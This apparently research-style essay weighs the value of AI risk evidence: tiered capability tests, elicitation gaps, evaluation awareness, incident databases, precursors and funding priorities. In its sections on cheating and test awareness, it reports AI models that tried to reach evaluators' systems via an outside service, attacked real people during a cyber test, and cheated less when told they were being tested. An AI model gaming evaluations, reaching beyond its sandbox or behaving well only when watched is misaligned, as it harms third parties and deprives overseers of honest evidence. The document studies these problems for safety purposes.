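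An evaluation must also be necessary, meaning that no other evaluation gives at least as much information with less burden. The burden includes money, computing, staff time and intrusion into the provider's business. Someone who maximises ENBS would also reject a test if a cheaper one had the same EVSI. Mougan and colleagues find the comparison hard in practice because one test may be more informative about one aspect of a risk and less about another. EVSI would put both tests on a single scale, but the regulator would first have to specify the decision and its threshold, which are rarely included in the risk models in use.

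Finally, the burden must not clearly outweigh the benefit, which is a looser standard than choosing the highest ENBS. In the earlier uplift trial, every size from 25 to 800 participants had a positive ENBS. The largest trial, worth $17.5 million and costing $17 million, might well pass as balanced, even though a trial of 200 would have an ENBS about $10 million higher. Mougan and colleagues also weigh the burden against the size of the provider, whereas in an ENBS calculation a $1 million test counts the same for a start-up as for Google.

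Mougan and colleagues recommend testing in tiers. A regulator could start with a cheap test, such as multiple-choice questions, and require more demanding ones only if the first results are inconclusive or worrying. Their example is a criminal who uses AI to find unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval, a cheap test, points the model to the code that contains a planted flaw, so failure is reassuring but success is only weak evidence that the model could help the criminal. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work and takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to cost the most. Mougan and colleagues judge that each of the three is the least burdensome way to get a particular level of information, but they don't quantify the burden or the information.

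Testing in tiers can raise ENBS by reducing how often the developer runs the main test. Suppose the main test, worth $7 million, costs $2 million, for an ENBS of $5 million. A screening test costs $200,000, and every dangerous model passes it, as do 40% of safe ones. The screen has no value on its own, because more than a quarter of safe models pass. But if the developer gives the main test only to the 52% of models that pass the screen, the average cost falls to $1.24 million. Provided that any model able to pass the main test also passes the screen, the value stays at $7 million and ENBS rises to $5.76 million. As models improve, more safe ones pass the screen, and it eventually stops saving money. When 95% of safe models pass, 96% of all models need the main test, and the two tests together cost an average of $2.12 million, more than the main test alone.

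Mougan and colleagues also want to reconcile proportionality with the EU's precautionary principle, and would continue testing until evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. Evaluators using ENBS would stop when the next test costs more than it is worth, even if the remaining uncertainty is large. They would also count harm to outsiders, which a list of the provider's burdens can miss. In 2026, AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people during one of AISI's cyber evaluations. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and rebuilt its controls before resuming most of its testing around the end of September (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The cost of such a test includes the chance of harm to strangers and the information lost while testing is paused.

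### Tests that underrate the model

A tiered scheme treats a model's failure on a test as reassuring, which is justified only if the testers got the model to perform at its best. In the original Cybench tests, none of the eight models solved a task that had taken humans more than 11 minutes. Government testers in Britain and the United States later gave five models, including some of the original eight, custom software for working through the tasks. Each of the five then reliably solved at least 11 of the 14 tasks that had taken humans up to 32 minutes. An expert who relied on the first result would have underestimated the models' abilities and therefore the uplift.

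Testers now have less opportunity to evaluate capabilities well. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some say they get far less time with models before release, while computing costs are rising.

In the saturation example, poor elicitation lowers a, the share of dangerous models that pass. If it falls from 90% to 50%, the value of the test falls from $7 million to $3 million. Poor elicitation does more harm when the developer doesn't know about it. Suppose restricting costs $10 million, so that the developer releases only after a reassuring result. If 90% of dangerous models pass, failing the test lowers the chance that a model is dangerous to 2.6%, and the test is worth $5.8 million. If only 50% pass, failing lowers the chance to 11.6%, and the developer should still restrict. A developer who believes the 90% figure will release instead, and will on average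 lose $1.4 million more than with no test at all. This loss is possible only because the developer misjudges the test, since EVSI can't be negative for someone who knows how accurate the test is.

Cheating distorts the result in the other direction, because a model can pass without having the ability being tested. In one of AISI's cyber evaluations, a configuration mistake had made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. If it had obtained the answer that way, it would have passed a task that no model could solve legitimately. False passes are especially harmful when most models are safe. In the example, raising b from 5% to 15% does as much damage as lowering a from 90% to 50%.

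### Models that suspect a test

Even when a test is run correctly, a model may behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. It might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, or behave better than it would in ordinary use. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that this is a problem for the many policies that depend on such tests.

AI models now commonly suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on tests of models before their release. In 96% of runs of one of these tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to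 nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested and then behave as it would have anyway, so the 96% figure doesn't show how much information the tests have lost. Anthropic's own figures come closer to showing this. Its researchers look for internal signs that a model's belief that it is being tested has affected its choices, and they found them in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about which way the choices changed, or by how much. Modellers need to know both to correct the test results.

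Evaluators can estimate how much test awareness affects a result by running the same test with and without a hint that it is a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line identifying the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment in a single environment, and peralice calls the findings tentative. If they hold up, a correction for test awareness that works for one version may be badly wrong for the next.

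Models' suspicion that they are being tested has probably done less damage to capability tests than to tests of behaviour so far. A model that tries its hardest in a test shows what it can do, whatever it suspects. AISI found in 2025 that some models could underperform when told to, but it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously, according to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). That finding predates the most test-aware models. The safety lab Apollo Research (2026) is most concerned about tests for deception, where a model with something to hide has a reason to behave well while people are watching.

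When models suspect they are being tested, good results lose more of their value than bad ones. Suppose that the $7 million test measures behaviour, so that "passing" means misbehaving, and that suspicion of a test stops four-fifths of the misbehaviour in dangerous and safe models alike, about the drop that peralice found. Now 18% of dangerous models and 1% of safe ones misbehave. Misbehaviour still raises the chance of danger from 20% to 82%, but good behaviour lowers it only to 17%, instead of 2.6%, and the value of the test falls to $1.4 million. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the AISI incident and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. They likewise recommend treating such conduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

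Running the test more often would not help because every run has the same bias, so measuring the bias could be worth more than another test. If the developer for whom restricting costs $10 million took good behaviour at face value, they would release, with an expected loss of $16.8 million. If they knew that suspicion hides four-fifths of misbehaviour, they would restrict whatever the result and lose $10 million, so the knowledge is worth $6.8 million. Evaluators can look for this bias by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works, but that method may be getting weaker. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

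## Incident tracking

Incident reports describe real misuse and accidents, so nobody has to guess how a laboratory task or a benchmark score translates into harm. But the worst events are rare, so most years of records contain none.

### A quiet year

As in the valuation of a repeat uplift trial, take a $1 trillion catastrophe and a precaution that would prevent it for $5 billion a year, which gives a threshold of 1 in 200. An analyst's prior for the rate is a gamma distribution, a standard choice because new data update it by simple addition. This one has a shape of 0.1 and an exposure of 100 years, so it weighs as much as 100 years of records containing a tenth of an event. Its mean is 0.1/100, or 1 in 1,000, and the decision-maker does without the precaution for now. After some years of watching,

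updated mean = (0.1 + events seen)/(100 + years watched)

A quiet year lowers the mean to 0.1/101, a drop of 1%. One event raises it elevenfold to 1.1/101, or about 1 in 92, which easily justifies the precaution. But the prior gives only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of an event in the coming year, so a year of watching is worth about

0.001 × (0.0109 − 0.005) × $1 trillion = $5.9 million

The prior also gives a 5.86% chance that the true rate is above 1 in 200, and in those cases the rate averages 1.115%. Perfect information is therefore worth

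0.0586 × (0.01115 − 0.005) × $1 trillion = $360 million a year

Tracking incidents for a year is worth about 1.6% of that, while ten years would be worth 14% and a century 55%. The only result that could change the decision is an incident that causes $1 trillion of damage, so tracking helps only with the years that follow.

Watching is worth even less with a firmer prior. If the prior's shape is 1 and its exposure is 1,000 years, the mean is still 1 in 1,000, but one catastrophe raises it only to 1 in 500. Even then the decision-maker would decline the precaution, so a year of watching would be worth practically nothing.

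Road safety researchers have the same difficulty. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts the chance of a crash at any given moment between one in a billion and one in a million, and concludes that even extremely large datasets give noisy estimates. For biological weapons, Murray and colleagues note that the lack of attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk. But 30 years without an attack rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 10% a year, which is 20 times the threshold in the example.

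### Precursors

A precursor is a near miss or lesser event that happens more often than the catastrophe and provides evidence about the catastrophe's rate. *The fair reward problem* (2019) points out that the nuclear industry has had few real accidents but hundreds of non-negligible precursors.

If a precursor is exactly 100 times as frequent as the catastrophe, one year of tracking it gives as much information as 100 years of watching for the catastrophe. The updated mean is then (0.1 + precursors seen)/200. A year with no precursors halves the estimate to 1 in 2,000. One precursor raises it to 0.55%, just above the threshold, and more raise it well above the threshold. Under the prior, the chance of seeing at least one precursor in the year is 6.7%. A year of tracking is worth $199 million, or 55% of the value of perfect information.

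The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that precursors are 100 times as frequent as catastrophes. If the ratio were equally likely to be 10 or 1,000, with the same prior for the catastrophe, one precursor would be weak evidence of danger, because it is about eight times as likely to occur at a ratio of 1,000 as at 10. It would raise the estimate for the catastrophe only to about 1 in 500, and the decision-maker should wait for six precursors in a year before acting.

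| What the analyst tracks for a year | Value ($ million a year) | Share of perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe itself | 5.9 | 1.6% |
| A precursor, ratio known to be 100 | 199 | 55% |
| A precursor, ratio 10 or 1,000, analyst allows for both | 167 | 46% |
| A precursor, ratio 10 or 1,000, analyst assumes 100 | −43 | −12% |

An analyst who wrongly treats the ratio as known would recommend the precaution after a single precursor, and a decision-maker who followed that recommendation would do worse on average than with no tracking.

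The loss for the careful analyst looks small after one year, but it grows with a longer record. With a known ratio, ten years of tracking are worth 93% of perfect information. With the uncertain ratio, no length of record is worth more than 50%. One precursor every ten years could mean a dangerous catastrophe rate of 1 in 100 or a harmless one of 1 in 10,000, and counting precursors for longer can't show which. Learning the ratio is worth about $26 million a year to someone with one year of data, and about $180 million to someone with a very long record.

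Nuclear engineers estimate the ratio from a model of the plant. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021) distinguishes a degraded plant, such as one with a broken backup generator, from an event that could start an accident, such as a small leak of coolant. In both cases, engineers change the model to match what happened and calculate the remaining chance of core damage.

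AI has counterparts to both. A way around a model's safeguards that nobody has yet misused is like the broken generator, and a real attack that someone stops halfway is like the leak. In the ransomware scenario, criminals with AI who get into a network and install their malware unnoticed still have to disable the backups and lock the systems. Each of these two steps has a 50% chance of success, so a near miss at this point had a 25% chance of becoming a full attack. Both 50% figures are expert judgements, so the 25% is as uncertain as the risk model they come from.

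### What the databases and the law collect

The two main public collections of AI incidents both depend on news reports. The AI Incident Database takes public submissions and held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that also counts hazards, meaning potential dangers.

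Reporting duties are newer and narrower. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules as of May 2026. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office, while providers and deployers of high-risk systems report to national authorities. Nobody has a mandate to combine or publish the reports. The code of practice adds a duty to monitor models after release, but does not specify how to analyse the data.

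California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act require only a handful of developers to report catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a system. In almost every year there will be no catastrophic harm to report, so the most useful reports for estimating risk will probably be those of breaches and losses of control, which are potential precursors. Companies do not have to make the reports public, and unless they do, only the officials who receive them can learn from them.

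The records bear on all four parameters of a typical misuse model, but each has a gap.

| Parameter | What the records can show | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | People and groups who were caught or named | Everyone else |
| Attempts | Attacks that someone noticed and reported | Most failures |
| Chance of success | Known successes | The number of attempts to divide them by |
| Harm per success | Deaths, and some financial losses | Costs that victims keep private |

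*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors. When a company didn't disclose an incident, the comparison can't show whether the incident cost it nothing or the company withheld the cost.

Incident counts in media databases also depend on what journalists choose to cover. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), public attention to AI raises the number of reports, while familiarity makes each incident less newsworthy, and underreporting is probably the larger effect. Counts of the misuse that AI companies stop have a different bias, because a company that spends more on detection will report more misuse.

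Mengesha and colleagues show how much one report can change a count. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two cases in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from three entries that each summarised many cases, one of which was based on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

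### A test against compulsory reports

California law requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days and to report their mileage each year, which allows a direct check on incident counts drawn from media reports. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database from 2019 to early 2025. The state recorded up to 22 collisions a month, while the database never recorded more than four incidents. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, so the media count explains about 1.5% of the variation in collisions. Allowing for reporting delays raised the correlation only to 0.199.

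They also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", using each series separately. The two series gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

The number of incidents in the database was flat from late 2020 to late 2024, but incidents per million miles fell. The decline was not statistically significant, so the data don't establish that the cars became safer, but without mileage data no one could have tested whether they had.

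Abraham and colleagues still see a use for the database. By reading individual reports, they identified when the company Cruise started and stopped operating in California, and these dates matched two important changes in the collision record. This is a fair point, but the reports revealed changes in how many cars were on the road, which companies could report directly. They had also already compared the two series, so the test was not blind.

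### How much incompleteness matters

An incomplete record can still be valuable if people know roughly how incomplete it is. In the invented four-parameter example, the AI system makes about 25 additional attacks succeed each year. A register that recorded every one of them would reveal the product of attempts, uplift and safeguard failure, whose combined log-sd is 1.80. Ignoring chance variation in the count, this would be worth $55.6 million a year, more than the $45.4 million for knowing attempts exactly. The developer wouldn't need to know the three parameters separately to decide whether to restrict the system.

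If the register misses an unknown share of the attacks, so that the upper end of the 90% interval for the true number is ten times the lower end, the register is still worth $51.6 million, because the prior is far more uncertain than that. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends reporting such an interval, which widens as the possible share of unreported incidents grows.

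Failing to attribute attacks to AI does much more damage. If criminals carry out 1,000 similar attacks a year without the system, and that number varies by 10% from year to year, the 25 extra attacks can't be distinguished from the normal variation of 100. Identifying them requires knowing what the AI system did in each case. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) finds that the public databases lack the necessary activity logs, system details and information about the tools a system used. Developers have much of this information for their own systems, but outsiders can't check it.

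Such a register would also have to include failures before anyone could calculate a success rate from it. *Quantifying Automation Risk* suggests logging errors that people catch before harm occurs, and cites aviation's confidential reporting system as a mature example. It describes access to companies' audit data as the most direct way to get the missing denominators.

Mengesha and colleagues advise analysts to abstain when the plausible range for a quantity spans more than a factor of 100. Righetti's radicalisation rate, with its 100-fold interval, is at that limit. The rule is sensible for deciding whether a harm is rising or falling, but a developer who has to decide about a release can't abstain.

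### Software flaws, the best-documented case

Cybersecurity has far more data than any other area of AI misuse, but it still lacks much of the data that risk models need. Murray and colleagues estimated their figures for attacks without AI from threat intelligence, case studies and statistics that were often two or three years old. The age of the data helped, because few criminals were using AI at the time. A new baseline is becoming hard to collect because fewer attackers now work without AI.

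The most complete series counts software flaws, each of which gets a CVE number in a public catalogue. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 new flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck says researchers found most of them with the help of AI. According to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), 1,363 of the flaws have been exploited so far, or about 1.4%, a share that has stayed stable.

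A steady share of a doubled total implies that the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled, but other counts show slower growth:

- The American government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps its own catalogue of exploited flaws. Additions to it rose 37% while published flaws rose 105%, according to Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*.
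- Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, as Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports. That is a 67% increase in the monthly rate.

The three organisations have different standards for what counts as exploited. The tracking site Zero Day Clock does not calculate exploited flaws as a share of published ones, because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which increases the number of published flaws but not the number of attacks. It also warns that its sensors have detected attacks on only a quarter of the flaws known to be exploited, and none on Apple products. The share for 2026 may rise, since the median time from publication to exploitation was 80 days in the first half of the year.

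### Which series would change a decision

The total number of flaws found has changed decisions by software maintainers. Since late October 2026, the volunteers behind curl, a widely used data transfer tool, have accepted private reports only for serious flaws and asked people to post the rest publicly. But the total would not help an AI developer decide about a release, because it mostly measures how hard defenders are looking for flaws.

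For a company that uses the software, a list of exploited flaws is much more useful than the overall share. Suppose that an emergency repair costs $5,000 and that leaving an exploited flaw open until the next routine update costs $200,000 on average. The repair is worthwhile if the chance of exploitation is above 2.5%. At 1.4%, the company waits, and it would still wait if the true share were 1% or 2%. Learning that a particular flaw is under attack changes the choice, so a complete list is worth

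0.014 × ($200,000 − $5,000) = $2,730 per flaw

US federal agencies already use such a list. Under a June 2026 CISA directive, their deadline for fixing a security flaw depends partly on whether it is in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, and is three days in the worst cases.

An AI developer needs to know how much harm attackers add by using AI. In the ransomware scenario, harm without AI was $20 million a year, and experts expected AI to triple it. Restricting the system was worthwhile if AI added more than $30 million. If harm had grown as fast as any of the three counts of exploited flaws, AI would have added between $7 million and $20 million, and the developer should release the system. Murray and colleagues mention this kind of check as an advantage of numerical models, since there would be a review if a model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and it did not happen.

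However, none of the three counts includes the number of victims per exploited flaw. If attackers also used each flaw against twice as many victims, even the 37% increase would mean $35 million of added harm, and the developer should restrict after all.

Decoy systems can measure attempted attacks. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes how VulnCheck put deliberately vulnerable copies of a medical records program online in seven countries. In 23 days, the copies recorded more than 1,000 attacks from 12 internet addresses. The attacks targeted eight flaws, none of which was in CISA's catalogue. VulnCheck sells this kind of intelligence, so it has an interest in showing what the public catalogue misses, but the attacks are direct evidence of attempts, including those that would fail against a well-defended hospital.

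The decoys don't show whether the attackers used AI. Researchers could compare the number of attacks on the same decoys before and after the release of a strong model, but other changes in the same weeks, such as the publication of a new flaw, would make the difference hard to interpret.

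## Where the measuring effort goes

Value-of-information analysis favours feasible studies that could change someone's decision. Counting existing studies would partly show whether AI safety researchers choose them this way, but few people have done so. A first step is to list the parameters of a risk model and check which ones have been measured by uplift trials, capability evaluations and incident tracking.

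### Six parameters and three kinds of evidence

Some of the evidence comes from developers' own records. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. These are case studies, so they show what certain people tried to do but not how many others tried.

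Developers also learn things about their safeguards that testers can't. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations. Testers who attack a filter would never find this gap, because they measure how well the filter works when it is on. Suppose attackers get past a filter 2% of the time, and the filter doesn't run on 5% of the traffic they can reach. The safeguard then fails 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.9% of the time, more than three times the tested rate. Contractors are probably less dangerous than the general public, so Anthropic's gap may have done little harm, but the same mistake elsewhere could do much more.

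The last parameter in the table covers the steps an AI system might take to escape its developer's control, such as hiding its actions or copying itself. METR looked at some of these in 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let its staff test internal models. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR asked what harm AI agents inside a company could do, why they might try, and whether they would have the opportunity.

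| Parameter | Uplift trials | Capability evaluations | Incident tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors and intent | Nothing | Nothing | Cases that Anthropic stopped, with no total |
| Attempts | Nothing | Nothing | Attacks on decoy systems; reported cybercrime, seldom with a note of AI use |
| Uplift | 153 novices in a laboratory, 57 at a computer, 527 planning attacks | Many benchmark scores, which experts have to convert into uplift | Very little, because records rarely show whether AI helped |
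| Safeguard failure | Very little (Active Site's trial ran without the filters) | Hours that AISI's testers need to find a jailbreak | The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters |
| Harm per success | Experts' ratings of attack plans | Nothing | Reported financial losses; deaths in natural epidemics |
| Loss-of-control steps | A METR pilot on the speed of AI research | METR's and AISI's tests of models' research skill and behaviour | Mythos 5's attack on real people during an AISI test |

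The blanks in the first two rows are understandable, since neither experiments with volunteers nor tests of models can count criminals. But even descriptions of attackers lack detail. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls a more systematic and detailed account of them an underexplored opportunity in work on misuse. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

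### Counting questions, reports and grants

The table shows which kinds of evidence exist but not how much work went into each. The largest count so far covers benchmark questions. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies named in the EU's code of practice. They checked its sorting against that of human experts on a sample of 597 questions.

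| What the questions bear on | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Making things up | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication and self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

Prandi and colleagues also grouped the questions by the four systemic risks in the code. They placed 844 questions under loss of control, 813 of them in "misalignment" and only 31 in the rest of the category. Most of the misalignment questions test whether a model knows ethical theories from philosophy exams.

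Those figures exaggerate the neglect. The six benchmarks are mostly general exams, and Prandi and colleagues left out coding tests, which give some evidence of a model's ability to do AI research. They also left out the specialised danger tests that developers run, though their own review of company documents shows that OpenAI and Anthropic both use tests from SecureBio. The number of questions is also a poor measure of information. In the earlier example, a perfectly accurate benchmark score resolved only 23% of the log-variance in uplift, however many questions the benchmark had. A count of zero is easier to interpret, because a benchmark with no questions about evading oversight can't change anyone's estimate of it.

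Nobody seems to have made a similar count for system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, reports that developers follow no common standard and differ widely in the details they give, so a count would be hard to make. Uplift studies have the same problem. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) reviews the literature, finds few experiments on harmful uplift, and describes companies' methods as too different to compare.

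Anthropic's risk reports at least show what Anthropic chose to cover. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long and, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Only the misalignment part has a formal risk model. In the February report, Anthropic gave about two pages to the threat model for known chemical and biological weapons and about two to what its models could do. Attackers therefore got about as much space as model capabilities, but describing attackers takes much less work than measuring them.

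Measurement is getting harder even in the best-covered cells of the table. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. When METR assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR's staff had ten working days with the model and ran a small number of tests.

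Public risk models are even scarcer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' safety policies and gives OpenAI's policy 18% for risk modelling. OpenAI says it maintains a threat model for each main category of risk, but it has not published the details.

Nobody seems to have added up what funders spend on measuring each parameter either. Two known budgets both went to measuring uplift, but two are too few to show a pattern. Active Site's trial had a budget of $1.9 million, and the Hewlett Foundation budgeted $3.4 million for comparing benchmark scores with laboratory ability.

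### Proposals for what to measure first

Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, argue that evaluators should start with biological capabilities that could lead to a pandemic and test for them before a model's release. Such events also include epidemics in animals and plants and widespread environmental harm, and there may be little chance of stopping them once they begin.

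They object to the question earlier studies asked, which was whether a chatbot helps people plan a biological attack. They consider it ambiguous and too narrow, and it is hard to apply to AI models that design proteins or genomes instead of answering questions. They would ask whether a model makes high-consequence events more likely, whatever its users intend, so that the question covers careless scientists as well as terrorists. To list capabilities to watch, they start from the technical barriers that a US National Academies panel identified in 2018 and note which ones AI might lower.

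Their argument from scale is partly right. If both the expected harm and the cost of restricting a system are 1,000 times larger, every study of it is worth 1,000 times as much. But if only the harm grows, the value of studying it can fall to zero. If expected harm in the four-parameter example were $100 billion a year instead of $100 million, and restriction still cost $150 million, the developer would restrict the system whatever an uplift trial found. Righetti's bioterrorism model came close to this result when safeguards cost only $10 billion a year. Ranking by consequence therefore works best where the precaution is also expensive, as it would be for a widely useful biology model.

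The case for testing before release is stronger. Pannu and colleagues describe an academic group that left viruses infecting complex organisms out of a genomic model's training data and then made the model public. Within weeks, other scientists had trained it on such viruses. A test that finished after the release could not have prevented this retraining.

Murray and colleagues describe another way to choose what to measure, from researchers at Google DeepMind. The researchers drew on more than 12,000 real cyber incidents involving AI, asked experts which steps take up at least 10% of an attack's total resources, and then measured how much AI reduces the resources those steps need. This directs effort to the steps where AI could make the most difference. Like the Shapley shares in SaferAI's cyber models, though, it doesn't show whether a better measurement would change anyone's decision.

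In June 2025, the Federation of American Scientists brought together more than 50 experts from universities, companies and government. Its report *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) concludes from their discussion that evidence is the "binding constraint" on reducing biological risk. One participant pointed out that the research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and tested models from 2022. The federation suggests a permanent capacity for rapid evaluations and steady funding for benchmarks and real-world studies.

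The same experts also thought that governments could reduce the risk substantially right away, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, and some described early detection of outbreaks as "no-regret". Lack of evidence is an obstacle only for precautions whose worth is in doubt, such as restricting a useful model. Before funding research on the federation's policy options, it would help to separate those that are clearly worthwhile from those that need more evidence.

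### Does the field measure what is easy?

A fair amount of evidence supports the accusation. The radicalisation rate in Righetti's model is among the most valuable parameters to know exactly, but the table has almost nothing on it. Murray and colleagues complain that capability-based analyses, like those in companies' safety policies, often miss attackers' behaviour and choice of targets.

Researchers are often right to choose feasible studies. In the hypothetical example, the uplift trial was worth ten times as much as the survey of criminal groups, and by Righetti's numbers a laboratory trial is probably better value for money than a study of radicalisation.

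That defence assumes that no affordable study would tell us much about intent, and developers' records give some reason to doubt it. Righetti's figures imply that about five people a year worldwide would try to start an epidemic with AI available: 0.045 with doctorates in laboratory biology, 1.2 other STEM graduates and 4 people from the rest of the population. Some of these people may appear in AI companies' records. WDBO, a radio station, reported that Anthropic had found unnamed actors trying to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons.

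Suppose the leading developers agreed on what counts as an attempt, pooled their records and found five in a year. They would not know what share of all attempts they see, so let that share be uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, a log-sd of 1.40. If the errors in Righetti's radicalisation rates are shared across groups, that rate also has a log-sd of 1.40, and chance variation in a count of five adds about 1/5 to the log-variance. The count would resolve

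1.40² / (1.40² + 1.40² + 1/5) = 48%

of the log-variance in the radicalisation rate. With shared errors, a study of this rate had to resolve 51% to match a good laboratory trial, so the two would be worth about the same. Most of the cost of the count would be in agreeing on a definition. The definition is also the weak point, because asking a chatbot about a virus is a long way from trying to release one. If the share were uncertain by a factor of 30 in either direction, the count would resolve only about 30%.

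Another argument for capability testing is that developers can act on the results. A company whose policy ties safeguards to capability will respond to a test result, but it has no rule for responding to news that attempts have doubled. A study of attempts has no value to that company, but only because of how it wrote its policy. A regulator that weighs total harm would get value from both kinds of study. Companies probably also chose capability thresholds partly because they could measure capability, so their policies are weak evidence that capability matters most.

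A developer has less incentive to measure when much of the harm falls on outsiders. The uplift trial was worth $15.1 million a year if the developer counted all the harm. If the developer instead bears a tenth of the harm and the whole cost of restricting the system, it would restrict only if expected harm rose above $1.5 billion. The trial is very unlikely to show that, so it would be worth about $500 a year to the developer.

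A public commitment makes the trial even less attractive to the developer. If it has promised to restrict whenever expected harm exceeds $150 million, the trial has an 18% chance of forcing it to do so. On average, restricting would cost it $26.6 million a year and save it $4.2 million of harm, so running the trial leaves it $22.4 million worse off. Information can't have negative value for someone who is free to ignore it, but the commitment removes that freedom. This is a good reason for outsiders to pay for such studies, or for the law to require them.

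### When results reach a decision

Some measurements have clearly changed what people did. Amazon retrained a model and strengthened its filters after its trial of attack planning, and US agencies set repair deadlines partly based on CISA's list of exploited flaws. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens, or how often a result changes nothing.

A recent case at Anthropic has an unusually full public record but is hard to classify. The company's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and one way to meet it is for progress to be twice as fast as expected without AI's help. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the policy applies should Anthropic "observe or expect" such a doubling. In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 10 for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic said it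 had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this.

Five days earlier, METR had published an outside measurement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.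 On one index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), or 1.4 times as fast when other developers' models were included.

If we treat that interval as a lognormal distribution, the chance that progress on the index has at least doubled is between about 37% and 56%, depending on whether we centre the distribution on 1.9 or on the middle of the interval. After eleven weeks of privileged access, the index alone still left the odds of at least a doubling close to even.

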